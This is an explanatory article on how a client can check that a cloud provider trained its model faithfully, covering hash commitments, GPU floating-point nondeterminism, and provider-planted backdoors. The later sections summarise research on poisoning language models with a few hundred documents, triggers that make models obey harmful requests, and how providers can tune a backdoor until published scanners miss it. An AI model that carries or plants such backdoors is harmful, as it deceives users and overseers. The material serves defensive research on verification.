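# Verifying that a cloud provider's training run was faithful despite nondeterminism

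## Outsourced training and the promise of a faithful run

In outsourced training, one party pays another to train a machine-learning model. Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI, Together AI and OpenAI's fine-tuning service all sell some version of this. Most customers fine-tune an existing model, adjusting it with their own data. Even that needs costly accelerators, mostly GPUs, and people who know how to run them. According to Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *OVIG*, this is why organisations in fields like healthcare and finance hand the work to cloud companies. The customer sees very little of what happens on the provider's machines, so researchers in verifiable training look for ways to check that the provider ran the training it sold.

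*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an education start-up that wants to fine-tune Llama-70b, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a dataset it has curated to help students learn. The start-up lacks the hardware and perhaps the expertise, so it sends the data and a training recipe to a provider and gets back a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. The provider could have added data that spread misinformation, made the model push a political agenda on certain prompts, or done less training than the start-up paid for. If the model later behaves oddly, what can the start-up do?

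### One training step

Suppose the start-up has 100,000 examples and the recipe calls for three passes over them. Each full pass is an epoch. The provider's software doesn't look at all the examples at once; it draws a batch, say 100 of them, and runs the model on it (the forward pass). A loss function scores how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The software then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change. Finally the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write out in full, the update is

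$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}$$

where $W_i$ are the weights after step $i$, $\nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}$ is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. With batches of 100, an epoch takes 1,000 steps and the start-up's whole job takes 3,000. Every step starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, so a change at step 40 carries through to step 3,000.

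Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the training at one step, must therefore include this optimizer state as well as the weights for training to resume properly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that Adam's state takes twice the space of the weights. If the recipe updates every weight, a checkpoint for 70 billion weights in 32-bit numbers takes about 840 gigabytes. Keeping one for each of the 3,000 steps would take about 2.5 petabytes, so providers save only a few.

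Training also involves randomness in the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights, and often which parts of the model are switched off during a step. Software makes these random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. Specifying the seed therefore fixes these choices. The training specification consists of the seed, the data and their order, the architecture, the number format, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs).

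Not every client can specify the training procedure in advance. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training in scientific work, observes that scientists typically don't know the final procedure until after some attempts. It therefore fixes only things like the dataset and the required performance at the outset, and commits to one candidate procedure at a time. The start-up's task is easier because it is adapting an existing model with a procedure it can settle beforehand.

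### Three claims in one promise

A provider that hands over weights and an invoice is claiming that it used the agreed data, followed the agreed recipe, and delivered the weights that the training produced. *SciCheck* considers three kinds of misconduct, which correspond fairly closely to these claims: training on forbidden data, tampering with an otherwise normal run (for instance, by flipping the sign of the gradients), and skipping the training and submitting a made-up result.

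The claim about data fails when the provider adds or drops examples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a malicious employee of the provider adds examples to the training set and removes them after the run. The stored dataset looks clean, but the model now has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. The start-up's tutor would answer normally until a student typed the phrase. Ordinary quality tests can easily miss this because the testers don't know which phrase to try.

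Saving money is the more obvious motive for breaking the recipe. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples and gets one epoch over 50,000. That is a sixth of the work, or 500 of the start-up's 3,000 steps. The model might pass rough checks and still do worse on rare cases. This provider also breaks the first claim, because it left out half of the data. Other shortcuts are harder to notice, such as dropping part of each batch or computing in a lower-precision number format than agreed.

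The recipe can also fail when every example is genuine. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a small image classifier by controlling only which clean, correctly labelled examples it saw and when. With access to the model during training, their attacker got the trigger to work 91% of the time (±13 points), against 99% for a conventional attack with altered images. Without that access, the figure was 68% (±19 points). The classifier was trained on a standard benchmark, and the result is little evidence of how well the attack would work on a 70-billion-parameter language model. But it shows why a specification has to fix the data order, since inspecting every image in that dataset would have revealed nothing wrong.

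As for the third claim, a provider can do the whole run honestly and then edit the weights before delivery, or deliver a different model. It can also invent the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a training record is generally not hard to fake. For example, the provider can claim that the final weights were the random starting weights. Fine-tuning leaves less room for that lie because both sides can agree beforehand on the exact starting weights.

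Whether a check is adequate depends on the kind of dishonest provider the client is worried about. Arun and colleagues distinguish a lazy server, which wants to save work, from a malicious one. Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning against forgers who want to use less computation than the training would take. That may be enough against a lazy provider, which has little reason to cheat if cheating takes as much work as training. It may not be enough against a provider that wants to put a backdoor in a tutoring model used by thousands of students, because that provider may be willing to do twice the computation.

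### Who can see what, and who can pay for it

The start-up, as the client, knows its data, its training recipe and its bill, and it can query the finished model. It cannot repeat the run itself, which is why it hired a provider. In the running example it also receives the weights. A client who fine-tunes a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini can only query it, and Jin and colleagues stress that such a client has no evidence linking the answers to any particular training run.

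The provider, which researchers also call the "trainer", "server" or "prover", sees the whole training run and controls nearly all of it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an attacker who can only poison a dataset with one who runs the training and can also alter the algorithm. Much of the research on backdoor defences assumes the weaker attacker, but a client who outsources training faces the stronger one. An honest provider, meanwhile, has no ready way to prove its honesty.

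An auditor is a third party that repeats all or part of the training. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a non-profit, or a rival provider that the client asks to check the first. The auditor needs substantial computing hardware and access to the data, the code and usually the weights, so a closed model can be audited only by parties the provider is willing to show it to. Cost also limits how much can be audited. Choi and colleagues say that a government that re-ran every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

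Auditors can be wrong or corrupt, and then a referee, or judge, has to decide between two parties who both claim to have done the work properly. The referee has little computing power, though how little varies between designs. Srivastava and colleagues give one training epoch as an example of what their judge could manage, which would be a third of the start-up's entire run. In Arun and colleagues' design, the referee recomputes a single operation inside a single step, such as one matrix multiplication, and the client could plausibly take on that role.

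By default, whoever doubts the result has to pay to check it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) argues that the burden of proof belongs on the trainer, who should produce evidence during the run. This is clearly better for the start-up, but the evidence is useful only if the provider can't rewrite it later.

### Hashes, commitments and a tree of four checkpoints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always yields the same hash, but changing a single bit yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Hashing also takes little compute compared with training. Arun and colleagues needed around 15 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with eight billion parameters.

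The provider can commit to a checkpoint by sending the start-up its hash. When the provider later produces the checkpoint, anyone can hash the file and check that it matches. Until then, the provider gives away no weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) relies on such commitments in its proposal for checking that large training runs obey agreed rules. The developer first hands over only hashes of its training records, and the confidential data stay where they are.

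Much of the protection comes from when the provider makes its commitments. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the provider must commit to its final weights and saved evidence before a random draw decides which stretches of the run to check. If the draw came first, the provider could do honest work on those stretches alone. Jin and colleagues have the provider publish a hash of the base model before any contract exists, so that it cannot prepare a tampered base for a particular client. Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from hashes of all the training examples plus a short number that the provider picks. Changing one bit of one example then changes the seed and reshuffles all the data, which makes it very hard to design examples for a chosen moment in the run.

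A long run produces many checkpoints, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with one hash. Say the provider saves the start-up's model after steps 750, 1,500, 2,250 and 3,000. It hashes the four checkpoints to get $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$, then hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the pair of results:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

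Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The start-up receives only the root. If an auditor later asks for the third checkpoint, the provider sends it with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor hashes the checkpoint to get $h_3$, hashes $h_3$ and $h_4$ together to get $h_{34}$, hashes $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ together, and compares the result with the root. The provider has to send two extra hashes when there are four checkpoints, and ten when there are 1,024.

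The tree also helps locate a disagreement. An auditor who has repeated the run builds a second tree and compares the two. If the roots are equal, all four checkpoints agree. If the roots differ but $h_{12}$ matches, the first half of the run matches; if $h_3$ matches as well, the runs diverged between steps 2,250 and 3,000. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of search so that the auditor has to show where the provider went wrong, not merely assert that it did.

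A provider can commit to four invented checkpoints as easily as to four real ones, since the hashes only stop it from swapping them afterwards. Liu and Sharma add a record for every step that binds the data batch to the weights and optimizer state before and after it, and they then replay a random sample of the steps. Verification therefore still requires someone to repeat part of the training and compare the results.

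### When the second run disagrees

So the start-up hires an auditor. The provider supplies the data, the recipe, the seed and the root of its tree. The auditor runs all 3,000 steps and builds its own tree, but its root doesn't match the provider's.

Rerunning a computation and comparing the results is enough to check most software, but it shows very little about a training run because different types of GPU add and round numbers in slightly different ways. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They kept the software version and seed the same and switched on the available options for deterministic computation. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but runs on different types ended with different weights, and the distance between them grew as training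 went on.

Hashes make this worse because they don't show how close two checkpoints are. If two checkpoints differ only in the last digit of one weight, their hashes are as different as those of two unrelated files. The search through the tree will then probably stop at the first checkpoint, where the results of two honest machines would already differ, and miss any tampering later in the run.

The obvious solution is for the auditor to rent the same type of GPU as the provider, which may sometimes work. However, this shrinks the pool of possible auditors, and Choi and colleagues point to the case where the provider's hardware is proprietary or too expensive for anyone else to obtain. The auditor could instead compare the weights directly and ignore small differences, but someone would have to decide how small. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hawkeye* that a malicious provider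 might hide harmful changes within the differences an auditor has agreed to ignore.

The start-up now has two sets of weights that don't match. The provider blames the hardware, but an honest provider would give the same explanation. A second auditor using yet another type of GPU would most likely produce a third set.

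## Why two honest runs end with different weights

The provider and the auditor used the same data, seed and formulas, so exact arithmetic would have given them the same weights. But computers store most numbers approximately, and the error in a long sum depends on the order in which the chip adds the terms. The training specification doesn't fix that order.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa). The 32-bit format, FP32, stores 23 mantissa bits, or about seven decimal digits. FP16 stores ten bits, and BF16, another 16-bit format, stores seven. The numbers a format can hold are further apart the larger they get. In FP16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, but between 32,768 and 65,504, the largest finite value, they are 32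 apart. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

Badash and colleagues show what this does to a sum of three FP16 numbers, $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$ and $c = 1$:

$$(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$a + (b + c) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line $b + c$ should be −65,503, which FP16 can't represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that grouping the terms differently can change the result. Both answers comply with the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, which fixes the result of each addition but not the order of the additions.

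The same thing happens inside a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Dot products make up matrix multiplication, which takes most of a neural network's computing time. Badash and colleagues multiplied (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0, presumably because the L40S added the small terms to a large one before the large ones had cancelled. But the same researchers found that the two generations of chip add in the same structure, so the difference may come from how the software divided the work.

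Reordering changes most sums much less. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added up to a million random numbers in their stored order and then in a shuffled order. The totals differed by at most about three parts in $10^{15}$. They used a 64-bit format, though, and the formats used for training keep far fewer digits.

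### The same machine twice

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and many of them may contribute to one sum. A simple way to program this is with atomic additions, where each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first, which changes from run to run with scheduling and memory delays.

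In a language model, the main source of variation is attention, the operation that relates each word to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, computes gradients by splitting the text into blocks and giving them to different parts of the GPU. Several parts then add contributions to the same gradient atomically, in an order that can vary between runs. Most other operations in a language model keep each sum within one part of the GPU, where the order is fixed. Matrix multiplications vary only if the software splits a single sum across parts, which is rarely needed with large training batches.

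One such operation can make every run unique. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers by topic. They held everything constant except the order of additions in one PyTorch function, `index_add`. After ten epochs, all 1,000 runs had different weights, so no two checkpoint hashes would have matched. Yet the models reached similar losses, and their outputs differed on average by about four parts in a million.

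Runs can also differ because a library that selects among several versions of an operation at runtime may select a different one next time. Other possible causes are reading uninitialised memory and drawing random numbers without a set seed.

Frameworks such as PyTorch offer deterministic settings that replace the varying operations with versions that always add in the same order. These settings work, but with gaps. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues requested a deterministic version of another function, `scatter_reduce`, they got an error, and they warn that the documentation may be incomplete or wrong. But *FoldAttention* (2026), which presents a new deterministic version of attention, reports three 2,000-step training runs from scratch that ended with the same weights down to the last bit. The ordinary attention code in the paper's comparison reproduced its own results on at most 8% of the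 input shapes.

### A different type of GPU

The deterministic settings fix the order of additions for one type of chip, but other types may use a different order. Srivastava and colleagues used a Titan Xp with 3,840 cores and an A40 with 10,752. To keep the cores busy, the software cuts a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the card. One card might add 16 products as four groups of four and another as two groups of eight. Each card can then produce the same result on every run, even though the two cards' results always differ. Cache sizes and memory speeds also differ, which affects the order in which the pieces finish.

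Even with the same grouping, the chips may round differently. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication, add products in an internal format whose rounding rules are only partly public. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list other differences they had to remove to make training match across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

One source of difference is the fused multiply-add. Hardware can compute $a \times b + c$ as one instruction that rounds once, or as two instructions that each round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and take $a = 1.23$, $b = 1.45$ and $c = -1.78$. The product is 1.7835. If the machine rounds it to 1.78 before adding $c$, the result is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0035. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, selects which form to use,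 and the selection may differ between types of hardware.

Chips also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, the values closest to zero. In FP32 these are smaller than about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Computing with them is slow, so Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

Random numbers can also differ between GPUs, for reasons unrelated to rounding. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch the same seed on five types of GPU and asked for random integers. Lists of up to 40,960 numbers were identical on every card. At 40,961 numbers an older card's list differed, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti's did too. For long lists, the generator divides the work among parallel threads in a way that depends on the card. Training uses such lists for dropout, which switches off a random selection of a model's internal values at each step. If the start-up's provider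 and auditor drew different selections, they would compute different updates from the first affected step, and no allowance for rounding would cover the difference. The problem is easy to avoid. Srivastava and colleagues drew the numbers in batches of 40,960 or fewer. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the list, so the hardware doesn't affect the result.

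### A different number of machines

Large runs spread each batch over many GPUs. Suppose the provider splits the start-up's batches of 100 examples over four GPUs, 25 each, and the auditor uses five GPUs with 20 each. Each GPU adds up the gradients from its own examples, and then the GPUs combine their totals over the network in a step called an all-reduce. Both arrangements add the same 100 gradients but group them differently, so floating-point rounding will usually produce slightly different results, even if every GPU is the same model.

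A change in cluster size can also change the data order. Donaghy and colleagues point out that ordinary data-loading software may repeat the same order for a given number of workers but change it when that number changes. This is a much bigger change than a rounding error, and strictly speaking it breaks the training specification. It could happen to an honest provider that loses a machine halfway through and finishes on the rest, and deterministic settings wouldn't prevent it.

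Donaghy and colleagues tried to remove all of these differences when they trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on six machines with eight GPUs each. They derived the data order from the seed and the dataset alone and fixed the order in which the machines combined their gradients. An auditor with a single GPU can then repeat any one training step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn.

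### What a fixed order costs

Fixing the order usually slows the computation because some threads or machines have to wait for others. The measured slowdown varies enormously with the operation. The figure for cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, comes from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021).

| Computation | Cost of a fixed order | Measured by |
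|---|---|---|
| Sum of 4.2 million numbers, fastest deterministic method | 0.2% longer on a V100 GPU, 4.5% on a GH200 | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| `index_add` on an H100 GPU | 161 microseconds instead of 12.8 | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| Ten epochs of the small graph network | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| cuDNN operations | About 15% slower | Summers and Dinneen |
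| Gradient computation in FlashAttention-3 | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | Qiang and colleagues |
| Gradient computation in FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 | 24% and 19% longer | *FoldAttention* |
| Whole training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with FoldAttention | Within 0.5% of the ordinary version | *FoldAttention* |
| All-reduce over two, four and six machines | 1.13, 1.59 and 3.54 times as long | Donaghy and colleagues |

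The large penalties apply to single operations, but a client pays for whole training steps. Much of the penalty also seems to come from poor scheduling. Qiang and colleagues showed that the deterministic version of attention left parts of the GPU idle, and that rearranging the work made its gradient computation up to 1.28 times as fast. If the result of *FoldAttention* holds up outside its own tests, deterministic training of a language model on one type of GPU will take almost no extra time. The penalty is still larger for graph networks that rely on `index_add`, and for clusters where the number of machines is not a power of two. The all-reduce of Donaghy and colleagues works best with powers of two, which explains much of the jump at six.

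The start-up can therefore reasonably ask its provider to train deterministically. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly do so anyway, because repeatable runs make faults easier to diagnose. But the run would repeat only on the same type of hardware in the same arrangement. Getting identical results across different hardware slows training far more. With their library RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues trained at about a fifth of the speed of optimised PyTorch.

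### How a last-bit difference grows

If rounding errors stayed in the last digit, an auditor could ignore them. They don't always stay there, because each training step starts from the weights of the previous one. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the auditor's and the provider's weights after step $i$. Subtracting one party's update rule from the other's gives, approximately and for small differences,

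$$d_i \approx (I - \eta H)\, d_{i-1} + e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the new rounding difference from step $i$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes with the weights. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the old difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards, because this factor is between 0 and 1, and grows where the loss curves downwards, because the factor is above 1. With $\eta\lambda = -0.01$, the factor is 1.01, and 3,000 steps would multiply the difference by about nine trillion.

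No real run behaves like that for 3,000 steps, because the curvature keeps changing and the approximation fails once the difference is large. But the approximation helps explain what Summers and Dinneen found when they changed a single bit. They trained a 14-layer image classifier for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Then they repeated the run, changing only one weight in the first layer to the next number FP32 can store. In their example, −0.0066514308 became −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end, both models were about 90% accurate.

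The models reached similar accuracy but made different predictions. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a random weight each time, and any two of the resulting models disagreed on average on 10.6% of the test images. When they varied everything at once, including the starting weights and the data order, the figure was 10.7%. The rounding differences from cuDNN alone gave 10.5%, although in one test of a single operation they had changed the output by just 0.003%. A small language model showed the same pattern, with 17.7% disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.4% with every source of randomness on. The effect was weaker on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits (0.30% against 0.56%). It vanished in linear models, where the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, but adding one hidden layer brought it back.

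So hardware differences can matter as much as a new seed in a long run from random starting weights, but it is less clear whether they usually do. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a small change from the effect of its timing. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both copies deterministically on the same data in the same order. They then measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it rises, the copies have settled in separate valleys of the loss.

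Disturbing a single weight at the start of training sent a 20-layer image classifier to a different valley. After only 0.5% of the training, disturbances of the same size had a much smaller effect. Halfway through, only very large ones, around a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, made any difference. The distance between the weights also did not show the exponential growth that the simple formula suggests for constant curvature.

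This seems to conflict with another result from Summers and Dinneen. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before switching on a source of randomness, and the final models still varied almost as much as if it had been on from the start. But the two experiments measured different things. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the run once and then left it alone, while Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until the end and measured the spread of accuracies. Using different hardware is closer to what Summers and Dinneen did, because it adds a new error at every step, but each error is tiny. Neither experiment establishes what happens over the last nine tenths of a run when it is repeated on a different type of GPU.

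The start-up is fine-tuning, which should make its runs diverge less. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights. Language models are a partial exception, because longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable for BERT, an older language model, and OLMo, an open one with billions of weights. Kwok and colleagues also say that researchers have barely studied the training dynamics of models with billions of parameters. It would be rash to assume a figure for the start-up's 70-billion-parameter model without measuring it.

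### Hardware differences against a new data order

Srivastava and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between the effects of changing the hardware and changing the training recipe. They trained ten pairs of models that differed only in data order and ten pairs that differed only in GPU type, then measured the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in each pair, and between their outputs.

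| Distance between the two models | Different data order | Different GPU type |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 133.2 ± 9 | 1.1 ± 0.07 |
| Outputs | 5.3 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.02 |

Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU did, and the outputs about 20 times as far. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that data order and low-level rounding led to almost the same amount of disagreement. This may be partly because their models trained from random weights for about 49,000 steps, which gave small errors plenty of time to grow. Srivastava and colleagues don't state beside their figures whether they measured their image classifier or their fine-tuned language model. If it was the language model, the small effect of changing the GPU would agree with Kwok and colleagues' findings.

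There is no universal figure for how far apart two honest runs should end up, even for a single sum. Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated sums of a million numbers many thousands of times and found that the size of the variation depended on the GPU and on the numbers being added. The errors followed a bell curve with one method of adding, but not with purely atomic additions. In neural networks, the gap also varies by layer. Srivastava and colleagues saw larger differences between GPU types in convolutions, which involve many multiplications, than in layers that only rescale their inputs.

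The differences are easiest to interpret before they grow. If the start-up's auditor loads the provider's checkpoint from step 1,500 and repeats only the next few steps, both parties begin with exactly the same weights, so any gap comes from those steps alone.

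## Backdoors planted by the provider, and what tests of the finished model can show

The start-up could also test the model it received instead of repeating the run. It can question the tutor, score the answers and inspect the weights. If such tests reliably revealed backdoors, the start-up would not need to repeat the run to check for them, and differences between GPUs would matter much less.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a client who sends a provider a network design and a dataset, and accepts the returned weights if they score well on examples the client has kept back. The provider may produce those weights in any way, including setting them by hand. In one experiment, a backdoored classifier of US street signs mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, so a client who checked only accuracy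 would have accepted it. The backdoor also partly survived further training. A backdoored network retrained on Swedish signs was still 25% less accurate on average when the trigger was present.

### How few examples a backdoor needs

An attacker who can only slip examples into the training data is weaker than a provider, but can still plant a backdoor with very few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

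Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data. In further experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples in each affected batch and the frequency of such batches. Neither made much difference, except that putting many poisoned examples in each batch raised the total needed. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, a provider that cheats only through the data has to tamper with quite a few steps, which makes it easier to catch by replaying some of the run's steps. A provider that also changes the algorithm may not face this limit.

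The start-up's 100,000 carefully chosen examples may not protect it from a few bad ones. When the same researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the backdoor. Continued training on clean data did slowly weaken a backdoor, but they didn't test whether one planted early would survive a developer's later safety training. The start-up's provider can avoid this weakening by planting the backdoor last, because it delivers the final model.

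### Scanners, and a provider that can try them first

Backdoor scanners look for signs of an unknown trigger. Some search the training data for unusual examples, or look at how the model represents those examples internally. Jia and colleagues point out that these scanners don't help a client who outsources training, because the provider can hand over a clean dataset and claim to have trained on it.

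Other scanners need only the model and a few correctly labelled examples. Neural Cleanse, a widely studied scanner for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to each class. A much smaller change for one class than for the rest may indicate a trigger. The scanner measures how far the size of that change is from the median across classes, in units of the typical deviation, and flags the class if the result is above 2.

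Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on small image classifiers with the kind of trigger it was designed to find. When the simulated provider changed one training setting for the backdoored images, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. The test used only ten models per setting, and the change that helped backdoors evade detection also weakened them. But the client can't see or control that setting. Jia and colleagues propose having several cloud providers repeat parts of the run instead of inspecting the finished model.

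Scanners for language models have improved since then. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack generates text from the suspect model, hoping to extract memorised poisoned examples, and tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would raise no alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 tries. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth of the start-up's 70 billion.

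A trigger can also be a way of writing rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from this model, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests that sampling would give the scanner little evidence of a trigger like this one.

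Another method examines only the weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that picked out a word fragment of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small language models. It failed in all 16 cases against an attacker who knew the method and adapted to it.

*BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. Its detection experiment used a Llama model with one billion parameters. Its removal procedure cut the success rate of triggers from 95–99% to under 1%.

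The start-up could also monitor for triggers while students use the tutor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports separating triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly in tests on language models. Detectors based on the model's internal activations did worse when the trigger was complex.

A clean scan is some evidence that the provider didn't plant a backdoor, particularly a careless one. It is weaker evidence against a planned backdoor, because the provider can download the published scanner, run it on its own model, and keep adjusting the training until the scanner no longer flags the model. The client usually has one model to test and doesn't know how many versions came before it.

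### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, even a better scanner can't settle whether there is a backdoor, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They consider classifiers that answer yes or no. An honest training procedure produces a model $h$. A dishonest one produces a model $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can take any input and change it slightly so that $\tilde{h}$ gives the opposite answer. Let $T$ be a test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$,

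$$\left| \Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] \right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. So a test may raise alarms, but it raises them almost equally often for honest models. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model. White-box undetectability also covers tests that read all the weights and the training data.

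The black-box theorem applies to any training procedure for classifiers. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so running more tests wouldn't help.

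A tester who has the weights can't find such an input either, but might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which the construction does not disguise. The black-box theorem is therefore most worrying for clients who can only query their model. The start-up specified the architecture and has the weights, so it has a better chance of noticing added parts.

The white-box theorem concerns a much narrower class of models, built from random Fourier features. These have a single hidden layer and compute

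$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is a dot product. The procedure draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. In the backdoored version, the random numbers contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to the input that flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve those problems efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction, under a different assumption, for random networks with ReLU, a more common activation function.

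### Who supplies the random numbers

In the white-box construction, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeats the run with those numbers will get the provider's model, and on matching hardware the hashes will match. Disclosing the random numbers doesn't expose the tampering, because nobody can efficiently tell that they are not random.

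Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The simplest remedy for the start-up is to choose the seed itself and write it into the training specification.

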